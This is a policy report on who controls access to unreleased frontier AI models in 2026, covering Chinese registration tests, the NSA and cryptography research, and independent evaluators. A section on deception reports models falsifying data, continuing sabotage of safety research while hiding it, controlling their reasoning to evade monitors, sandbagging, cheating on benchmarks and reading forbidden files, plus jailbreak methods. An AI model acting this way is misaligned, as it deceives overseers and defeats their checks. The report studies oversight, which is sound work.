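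The company first tests its own service against a national standard, whose current version took effect in November 2025. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything. Local officials then review the application and test the service before the national regulator registers it.

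Unlike the American review, this system uses a public standard, applies to small companies too, and has officials approve a service rather than its individual customers. But its tests enforce political censorship and reveal little about whether a model can hack into a bank. The system also exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a laboratory can work with a powerful unreleased model for months without registering it. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for more monitoring of AI risks but keeps the registration system.

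Foreign governments gain little from these tests, because the detailed results stay with the company and the regulator. Yet foreign governments can often examine Chinese models more freely than American ones. CAISI and UK AISI did not need the Chinese government's approval to test Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

### The American case for going first

Giving allies access carries risks as well as benefits for the United States, because each additional government adds people and computers that a spy could target.

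The EU's rules add to this concern because the Commission can ask for a model's weights, let outside experts examine them and have the developer switch off its logs. An American official could reasonably fear that someone might copy the model or misuse it without the developer noticing. The rules do require experts to follow security protocols and keep what they learn confidential. The Commission could also agree to leave the weights on the developer's servers, with an independent record of the testers' actions that the developer could open only after a suspected leak.

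The United States also wants allies to build on American technology. Froman describes a trade-off between that aim and the risk of sharing the most powerful models. He compares American control over access to China's control over magnets, and expects some countries to choose weaker models if nobody can cut off their access to them. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, draws a similar lesson for allied governments, that Washington can use access to AI as a foreign policy tool.

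Even if a short head start for American defenders is justified, American networks seem to have gained little from the last weeks of ENISA's three-month wait for Mythos 5, because many American organisations had been using the model since June. The case for excluding ENISA from Mythos 5.1 in early September was stronger, because that model was new.

### Proposed responses

One response is a formal agreement between governments on access. RUSI wants shared definitions of each level of access and published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner. Access would be temporary and cover only what the test requires. Governments could start with minimum rules on disclosure and add formal standards later. Even a classified review could follow a common template. Such an agreement would make refusals easier to challenge, but Britain already had an agreement with the United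 States when the White House asked developers to withhold their models from British testers.

Governments could also recognise each other's tests. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories, which saves both from inspecting every plant abroad. For AI, the Commission would accept an American test report instead of testing the same model again. Fewer people would then have access to the model, which would partly address the American concern about leaks. But the Commission would need to see the report and trust the method, and CAISI has published almost nothing about unreleased American models since June. Recognition could also replace only part of a European test, because the American review covers only cyber skills, while the AI Act also covers biological weapons, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

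Other governments want models of their own. The Commission has proposed a law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure and a strategy that includes AI tools developed in the EU. RUSI reports that a group of companies in Britain, including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. A domestic model would protect users from being suddenly cut off from American models and give defenders a tool of their own. Officials would still need access to the next American model to assess how dangerous it is.

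Open-weight models are available sooner and cost less. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that they let more people check for faults and let poorer countries adapt a model to their own needs. In June it cited an estimate that open models were six to nine months behind the best closed ones, and predicted that an open model with Mythos's abilities would be widely available within a year. The Stimson Center acknowledges that attackers will be able to download that model too, and wants governments to spend more on repairing software and strengthening networks. It criticises a proposal to cut CISA's 2027 budget by $700 million. Other governments can do this work without American permission, though without early access they will have less warning of which flaws to repair first.

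## Academic researchers and the precedent of cryptography

Access controls are a heavy burden on American universities, where foreign and American researchers share laboratories. Academics have faced similar restrictions in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes. The NSA, which now sets the classified threshold for reviewing unreleased AI models, has tried since the 1970s to influence what academic cryptographers study and publish. In late 2026, it turned its attention to AI companies' cryptography research.

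### A threatening letter and two secrecy orders

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the ideas behind modern cryptography. The NSA acknowledged that the two men had used no secret material but still regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal agency history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

The following July, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on the subject. He warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address, and the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, later denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work.

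Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal, but that Hellman could go to jail if a court disagreed. The lawyer advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because they were not Stanford employees and the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman gave the talks in October 1977 while the two students stood on the stage, and the government took no action.

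The secrecy orders of 1978 had the force of law under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office forbid an inventor to disclose an invention. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent. Six months later he received a letter threatening a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he revealed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The letter gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982).

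Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Inman had decided to "err on the side of national security", according to a passage quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). After the inventors protested and newspapers reported both cases widely, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

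### Voluntary review of papers in the 1980s

Inman also sought a law restricting cryptography research, but found no support in Congress or the Carter administration. The American Council on Education then set up a study group in 1980, whose members included academics and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with three members chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA. Complying with the agency's requests or the committee's recommendations would also be voluntary.

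By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those concerns were resolved. Davida, a member of the group, had dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The NSA worried instead that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage. The system lasted about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied.

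This control over cryptography papers was weak, but it gave authors more protection than developers are known to have under Executive Order 14409. Authors knew the procedure, could expect reasons and could appeal to a body on which the NSA's appointees were a minority. It helped that the field was small, with a few dozen researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year.

The agency had more influence over money and technical standards. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major government funder of basic research. In 1980 it warned the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the widely used RSA cipher, and suggested that the two men seek NSA funding instead. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The NSF funded both men, but Adleman's grant required him to hold back potentially classifiable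 results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to that wording and negotiated different terms for his grant.

The NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the secret key in the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks used, from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so removing eight made the key 256 times easier to guess. Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a stronger standard and failed.

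Officials had little success suppressing cryptography papers, but researchers could not secure a grant or a stronger national standard by publishing. Access to an unreleased AI model is like a grant because whoever controls it can withhold it without forbidding anyone to speak.

### Encryption code and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s the US government still treated encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. He sued in 1995, arguing that the licence rules stopped him from teaching his own work, presenting it at conferences or posting it online.

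In Bernstein's lawsuit, a federal district court agreed that source code is a form of speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls, allowed people to publish encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government. The lawsuit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the constitutional question. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but later courts do not have to follow his case.

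His argument rested on the rule against prior restraint, under which the government can rarely forbid speech in advance. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect courts to treat the classification of academic AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They concede this even though they favour restricting dangerous models.

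Mark and Scher think model weights probably do not count as protected speech. Even if weights were protected, they expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models or selling access to them, provided it had procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), including a prompt decision and a quick route to court. No public rule under Executive Order 14409 guarantees developers either safeguard. But a developer would first have to persuade a judge that a review described as voluntary had restrained it, and a professor who only hoped to use the model would have an even weaker claim.

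### The protection for fundamental research

The disputes of the late 1970s and early 1980s also produced protections outside the courts. A 1982 report recommended limits on using contract clauses to control scientific information, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). In 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which is still the basis of federal policy. It states that the products of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded work of this kind, the government should classify it, although the directive also allows restrictions under other laws.

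The export regulations also exempt most published information, the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, and what universities teach in their catalogue courses. A professor who invents a new way to test AI models can therefore publish it and teach it to a class that includes Chinese and Iranian students without asking the Commerce Department.

Under the regulations, the fundamental-research exemption covers the results of research but not controlled technology or software released to researchers for use in their work. If a company gave a university the weights of a controlled model, the resulting paper could be free of export controls, but the weights would remain subject to them, and a foreign student might need a licence to repeat the experiment.

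The terms of access can also weaken the protection for results. Research counts as fundamental only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information without affecting this status, but OpenAI's standard contract for outside testers requires the company's written approval before they publish. A university that signs such a contract to get a model may lose the exemption for its findings.

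These constitutional protections limit what the government can do to a researcher, but they don't oblige companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to share anything.

### The December 2026 request

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work and asked the companies to pause it.

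The New York Times revealed the request on 3 December. It reported that the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied, but two people told Reuters that all three had, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*).

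The day before the Times story, the NSA had publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. On 5 December the two companies explained part of the reason in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards.

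They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those on sale, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not mention a pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman came closer to confirming government control in a podcast the next day, when he said officials had "correctly" decided that "who sees what when" was up to them.

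Geo News reported that the NSA is considering more permanent rules. AI company staff might need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant findings first. It is unclear whether the rules would be binding or which agency would enforce them. One source said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to see it, a restriction Davida did not face.

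Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to part of this approach. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports delaying publication while people repair vulnerable systems, but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust ciphers because they have survived open attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. The joint statement cites her argument approvingly, although the reported pause seems to conflict with it.

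Temporary secrecy is easier to defend here than it was in the 1970s. The NSA worried then mainly that strong ciphers would make foreign messages harder to read, whereas a new attack could expose people who have no replacement cipher ready. The secrecy also has a natural end point, because both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum ciphers in the first half of 2027, though other organisations will probably take longer.

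Stopping the research could also give Chinese developers time to catch up. According to one of Reuters' sources, the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months. Some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applied to code-breaking, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of it. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

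The request may be part of a wider practice. VandeHei writes that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He does not name the models or his sources, and his account conflicts with the White House's position that release decisions belong to the companies.

### What universities can use in 2026

Academics can buy access to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra like anyone else, with the public filters in place. Universities have no general route to stronger or earlier versions, and no university was among the named partners in Project Glasswing. Mythos 5.2 is open to vetted security teams and life scientists who apply, so a biology laboratory has a clearer route to it than a computer scientist who wants to study the model itself. OpenAI also takes applications from security and safety researchers, and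 each company decides which applicants get access.

Public schemes do not give academics independent access to unreleased models. The National AI Research Resource, which the NSF launched as a pilot in 2024, has offered American academics only computing time and credits for commercial models. In Europe, a professor whom the Commission appoints as an expert may see a restricted model, but would be working for the regulator on its questions.

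Bommasani and colleagues recommend a legal safe harbour to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, but it would not give them access to models that developers keep private. The EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent because it lets approved researchers obtain data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. The AI Act gives academics no similar right.

Academics without this access still contribute to official tests. CAISI used Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench to score Mythos Preview, and most other universities could not check the result.

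### Foreign students and replication

A rule based on nationality is especially hard for universities to apply, because many of their graduate students in computer science come from abroad. The June export order covered foreigners inside the United States, as Just Security noted, and the later exemption for Mythos 5 applied only to employees of approved organisations. It might have covered a doctoral student paid as a research assistant but not one on a fellowship. Merkle and Pohlig had a similar problem in 1977, when they gave up their talks partly because they were students and not employees.

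Security clearances would exclude more people, since the government normally grants them only to US citizens. A professor could leave foreign students out of the project, but those students would lose the chance to write a thesis on the most capable models. Some universities, including Stanford, generally refuse research that excludes people by citizenship or keeps results secret. These universities would have to turn down the model or change their policy.

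Replication becomes harder even when every member of a team is American. Suppose one university tests an unreleased model and reports that it deceives its users. A second university needs the same version, with the same filters switched off, to check the result. The developer may refuse access or may already have replaced that version. Anthropic replaced versions of Fable about every 80 days in 2026, and peer review of the first paper can easily take longer than that.

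A developer could help by keeping a frozen copy of any model that features in published research and letting a second team use it on the company's servers, without releasing the weights. This would take computing power and staff time, and officials might still object to some members of the second team.

### Ciphers and frontier models

The cryptographers of the 1970s did not need the NSA's permission to work, because a mathematician could invent a cipher with a pencil and other people could check it with little more equipment. When *Scientific American* described the RSA cipher in 1977, its inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

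No university could build a frontier model on a cluster of 1,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would take about eight years of continuous work (10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds), and the model would be long out of date by then.

This dependence also makes research easier to stop. In 1980 the NSA needed the cooperation of dozens of academics at separate universities, who could complain to newspapers and had lawyers to defend their right to speak. Corrigan-Gibbs writes that Hellman and his colleagues found they could win the argument as long as it took place in public. In 2026 private requests to three companies reportedly halted much of the leading AI work on cryptography, and outside academics learned of the requests weeks later from the press.

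In hindsight, the NSA's fears of the 1970s look overstated. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the academics' ideas had spread more slowly than he expected, so the agency met less encrypted foreign traffic than it had projected. He added that today he would ask how quickly encryption could protect companies as well as governments. But his change of mind is about encryption, which protects people, so it is weaker evidence about AI models that can find ways to attack computer systems.

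Open-weight models give academics back some of their old independence. A university can download GLM-5.2, remove its refusals, let foreign students work on it and publish everything another team needs to repeat the experiment. But the university cannot learn from GLM-5.2 whether the safeguards on Mythos 5.2 work, or check the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have found in the internet's cryptography.

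## Independent evaluators outside government

Universities have no regular way to test closed models before release, but a few specialist organisations do. METR and Apollo Research are the best known. Others that have tested unreleased models include the research group Epoch AI, security firms such as Gray Swan and Trajectory Labs, and Andon Labs, which puts models in charge of simulated businesses. They all need the developer's agreement to do so.

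### Outside testers for five releases

Most public information about this testing comes from the developers' system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview names METR and Epoch AI but does not state how long they had for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 quotes METR's conclusions but does not state this either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is much more precise. The best records for OpenAI are its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and METR's own account (2026) of GPT-5.6 Sol.

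| Release | Evaluators outside government include | Time | Depth of access | Who could block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | METR, Epoch AI, Andon Labs | Undisclosed | Andon Labs had only an earlier version; otherwise undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | METR, Andon Labs | Undisclosed | METR: queries to a pre-release version of Mythos 5, and a little extra information | Undisclosed |
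| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | METR | Undisclosed | Queries to the final version and a "railfree" one, with raw reasoning | OpenAI |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | METR: 10 business days; Trajectory Labs: about 74 hours of work | METR: queries with visible reasoning, internal test results and a staff interview | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Apollo Research, Gray Swan | Apollo: 3 days | Apollo: queries to a near-final version, with visible reasoning on 2 of the days | OpenAI, if its standard contract applied |

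In every case where the testers' level of access is known, they queried the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its reasoning. None of these documents describes an independent evaluator examining a model's activations or weights.

According to METR, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication. Both sides informally understood this to be a check for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability", though it called the arrangement an excellent step forward.

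Anthropic has published at least one finding it might have preferred to leave out. Its staff had estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and METR wrote in the September card that these estimates may have been too high. METR also drew on a source it could not disclose, so readers cannot fully check how it reached its conclusions.

### Whether access narrowed after June 2026

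METR's access to Anthropic's models seems to have improved. In June it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. In September Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR still called its assessment preliminary and relied mainly on what Anthropic had told it.

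Outside testing of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, appears to have shrunk. The June card has sections on alignment tests by UK AISI and Andon Labs and on UK AISI's study of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. The September card's table of contents lists none of these, and UK AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release.

The White House's request about British testers may explain UK AISI's absence, but it did not concern Andon Labs. In April, before the government restrictions began, Anthropic limited Andon Labs to an earlier version of Mythos Preview and said it regretted doing so. Anthropic may have had too little time or staff to support another tester.

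METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the government-limited preview began, so the restriction to about 20 approved customers did not prevent METR's test or delay its report. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, but evaluators had also had to hurry with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, before the disputes over access.

Some limits on independent testing come from developers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that after Fable 5 went on sale, several organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate it. Anthropic's filters blocked or diverted some of their test questions. Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and a test loses much of its value if the developer has a copy.

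The record does not show the US government displacing independent evaluators. The June export order cut off all customers, presumably including evaluators, from both Anthropic models, but it lasted less than three weeks. The clearest loss of access linked to the US government was another government's. The evidence is limited, because for three of the five releases the developer did not disclose how long METR had for testing, and a private request from officials might never become public.

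### Deception and the limits of a hacking test

A cyber benchmark such as ExploitBench cannot be used to tell whether a model deceives the people it works for, because an honest model and a dishonest one with equal hacking skills should get the same score.

Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for deception in six environments. In one, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. It produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

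The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol looks large, but Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence of good or bad alignment. Astra's reasoning referred to the possibility of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo also had little time. The number of runs matters because, at a falsification rate of 0.17%, a tester who tried the same task only 100 times would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

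UK AISI had found a related problem in Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not name the tester in its card, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* attributes the work to UK AISI. The testers gave the model a record of a task in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine safety research, and asked it to continue. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

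In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output did not match its reasoning, which suggests that it was hiding what it was doing. The figure for Opus 4.6 was 5%. Mythos Preview never began it unprompted, and real users may rarely put a model in this position. But only a tester who could read the reasoning would have noticed the mismatch.

Reading a model's reasoning may soon not be enough to evaluate it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. Astra could also underperform on a test without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling their own reasoning. If this trend continues, testers who can see only a model's words will learn less from each new version,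 which strengthens the case for letting some testers examine models' internal states.

Dishonest behaviour can also spoil tests of ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

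| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator whose own test fails may have to rely on information from the company it is checking.

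METR nevertheless found the detected misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it, shared reports of internal incidents and not trained the model to make its reasoning look better. Such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions. METR said it could worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. In METR's view, ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

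### How government and independent testers differ

Government testers work for officials concerned with threats to national security. METR has concentrated on whether a model could automate AI research, which might make development too fast for anyone to check the results. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, but below expert level at open-ended research and conceptual argument. These results would not count towards the hacking threshold in Executive Order 14409.

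The range of risks a tester examines depends on its instructions as well as on who employs it. UK AISI is a government body and tests for deception and sabotage, while some private firms test only a model's filters. The American review is narrow because the executive order limited its scope, and a new order could widen it.

In June, UK AISI took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get a complete one.

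Contractors ran the outside tests of Fable 5.1's cyber filters that Anthropic described in the card. Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak, but its testers did build exploits in four sessions by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests and getting a weaker model to supply the critical steps. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. These results are encouraging, but they do not replace a British test of the same filters, because the contractors used different methods and worked for Anthropic.

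Outside evaluators and governments also have different conflicts of interest. A contractor may hope for more work from the company, and a non-profit needs the company to invite it back. A government may want to use the model or help its own industry compete. Having testers with different conflicts is useful because a government that played down a flaw in a model its military relied on could be embarrassed if METR found the same flaw.

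That check works only if someone can publish findings, and CAISI has largely stopped publishing its own on unreleased American models. METR and Apollo can keep public attention on risks that officials ignore, but they may need a developer's approval before they publish.

### Proposals for deeper access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that also cover how much a developer tells the evaluator about a model. They match the levels to terms in the European Union's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

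| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit | Term in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

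METR's work on Mythos 5.1 does not fit exactly into one level. METR had black-box access to the model, as in AL1, but the benchmark scores, questionnaire and interview gave it much more than minimal information. It had ten business days, half the 20 that the code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Mythos Preview would have been a candidate for AL3, because Anthropic called it a step change in finding and exploiting software flaws.

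Longer and deeper tests could help developers as well as the public. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with little time or context may overestimate a danger as well as miss one. A developer could protect its secrets by giving testers temporary accounts and recording everything they do. These measures would reduce but not remove the risk that an evaluator who works for several companies carries knowledge from one to another.

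*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, because testing a model would not reveal whether its developer guards the weights properly or ignores warnings from its own staff. Such an audit might have caught weaknesses that contributed to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as the minimum for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to soon reach AAL-2, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for AAL-3 and AAL-4 do not yet exist.

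The paper also proposes rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that might gain work or influence from such a system helped write the paper. That is a reason to examine the details closely, though they also know best how little access evaluators usually get.

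### Who qualifies an auditor and who guarantees access

Three recent schemes require or promise outside checks but leave much of the choice to developers. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist. A company could also hire an auditor without showing it an unreleased model.

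Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Yearly audits can examine a company's practices, but they cannot replace testing before each release, because Anthropic would release four or five versions of Fable between audits at its 2026 pace. The FRONTIER Act, if passed by Congress, would override the state's audit requirement.

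The EU code comes closest to a rule on testing each model. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models and to give those evaluators appropriate access, information and time. The code allows exceptions, including for a developer that searched early but could not find a suitable evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluators, so those it does not choose have no right to access the model.

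The FRONTIER Act would take that judgment away from the largest developers by having a federal official license the organisations that check them. Licensing would make it harder to hire an unqualified auditor, but it would also let the government decide who counts as independent. An administration that disliked an auditor's findings might be tempted to withdraw the auditor's licence. Brundage and colleagues would have a separate non-profit accredit auditors, with the government approving its standards.

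Barring any evaluator that has ever contracted with a developer would go further than the European Commission's rule and would exclude METR and Apollo. Requiring disclosure and a waiting period seems more practical while there are so few evaluators.

### What government agreements could add

Governments could use their agreements with developers to widen independent access. Governments have classified networks and secure buildings that a small non-profit could not afford, so a developer might allow deeper tests there than on an evaluator's own computers. Better facilities would also reduce accidents. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a more capable model might do more damage. UK AISI's accident in July shows that government facilities need careful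 design too.

Governments also have leverage that METR lacks. A company risks little if it stops inviting a non-profit, but it has more to lose by refusing an agency that buys its products or can restrict their sale. The strongest existing example is the European Commission's power to appoint outside experts and demand that they be given a model's weights. In the United States, CAISI could ask each developer to give at least one independent evaluator the same version of a model at the same time as the government. Executive Order 14409 does not include such a condition.

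Officials might require security clearances for evaluators working inside a government facility, which would exclude many members of mixed-nationality teams. They might also classify the results, so evaluators could tell the public less about a model even if they learned more about it.

Those terms are probably unavoidable for tests that contain weapons secrets or unrepaired software flaws. Apollo's test for falsified data labels contains neither, so an agreement could keep work like it outside the classified system and guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions after a short check for trade secrets.

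## Who decides and who can check: the cases compared

Independent evaluators have always needed the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. In 2026, the US government also began to control who could access some models. The table compares the main government interventions with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up voluntarily.

| Case and instrument | Legal basis | Who decided | Who was left out | Published criteria | Time limit | Appeal | What the public learned |
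|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026: company list | None needed | Anthropic | Everyone it did not invite | A broad description | None | None | 11 partners' names and detailed test results |
| CAISI testing, since 2024: agreements | Voluntary agreement | CAISI and each developer | Nobody | No | Not public | Developer can decline | Very little about unreleased American models |
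| More Mythos users, April 2026: objection | None stated | Administration officials | About 70 organisations | No | None | None | That officials objected |
| Pre-release review, June 2026: Executive Order 14409 | Executive order, voluntary | NSA director sets the threshold | Trusted partners, for up to 30 days | No | 30 days | No right to go to court | The order but not the framework |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026: export order | Export-control law | Commerce Secretary | Foreign persons, in practice everyone | No | None; lasted 18 days | None known; no court ruled | Each side's account, but no technical findings |
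| GPT-5.6, June 2026: request | None stated | White House offices | All but about 20 customers | No | None; lasted 13 days | None | That a limit existed, but no customers' names |
| British testers, September 2026: request | None stated | Office of the National Cyber Director | UK AISI | No | None | None | A leak and a brief explanation |
| Cryptography research, autumn 2026: request | None stated | NSA | Researchers outside a small team | No | None known | None known | A leak and a joint company statement |
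| EU testing power, since August 2026: statute | AI Act | European Commission | Nobody | Yes | Set in each request | EU courts | The rules, but no test results yet |

### The pattern and its exceptions

Four of the seven American government measures in the table were requests or objections with no known legal basis. Officials published no criteria for any of the seven, and the only known time limit is the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. The government announced the testing agreements and the executive order, but the public learned of the other five measures from reporters or from the companies. Chatham House described a shift towards "ad hoc government control" in July, before the requests about British testers and cryptography.

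Four of the restrictions have since ended, all after private talks. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the export order, never got a ruling. An organisation that officials will talk to can apparently get a restriction lifted within weeks, and everyone else has to wait for somebody to negotiate.

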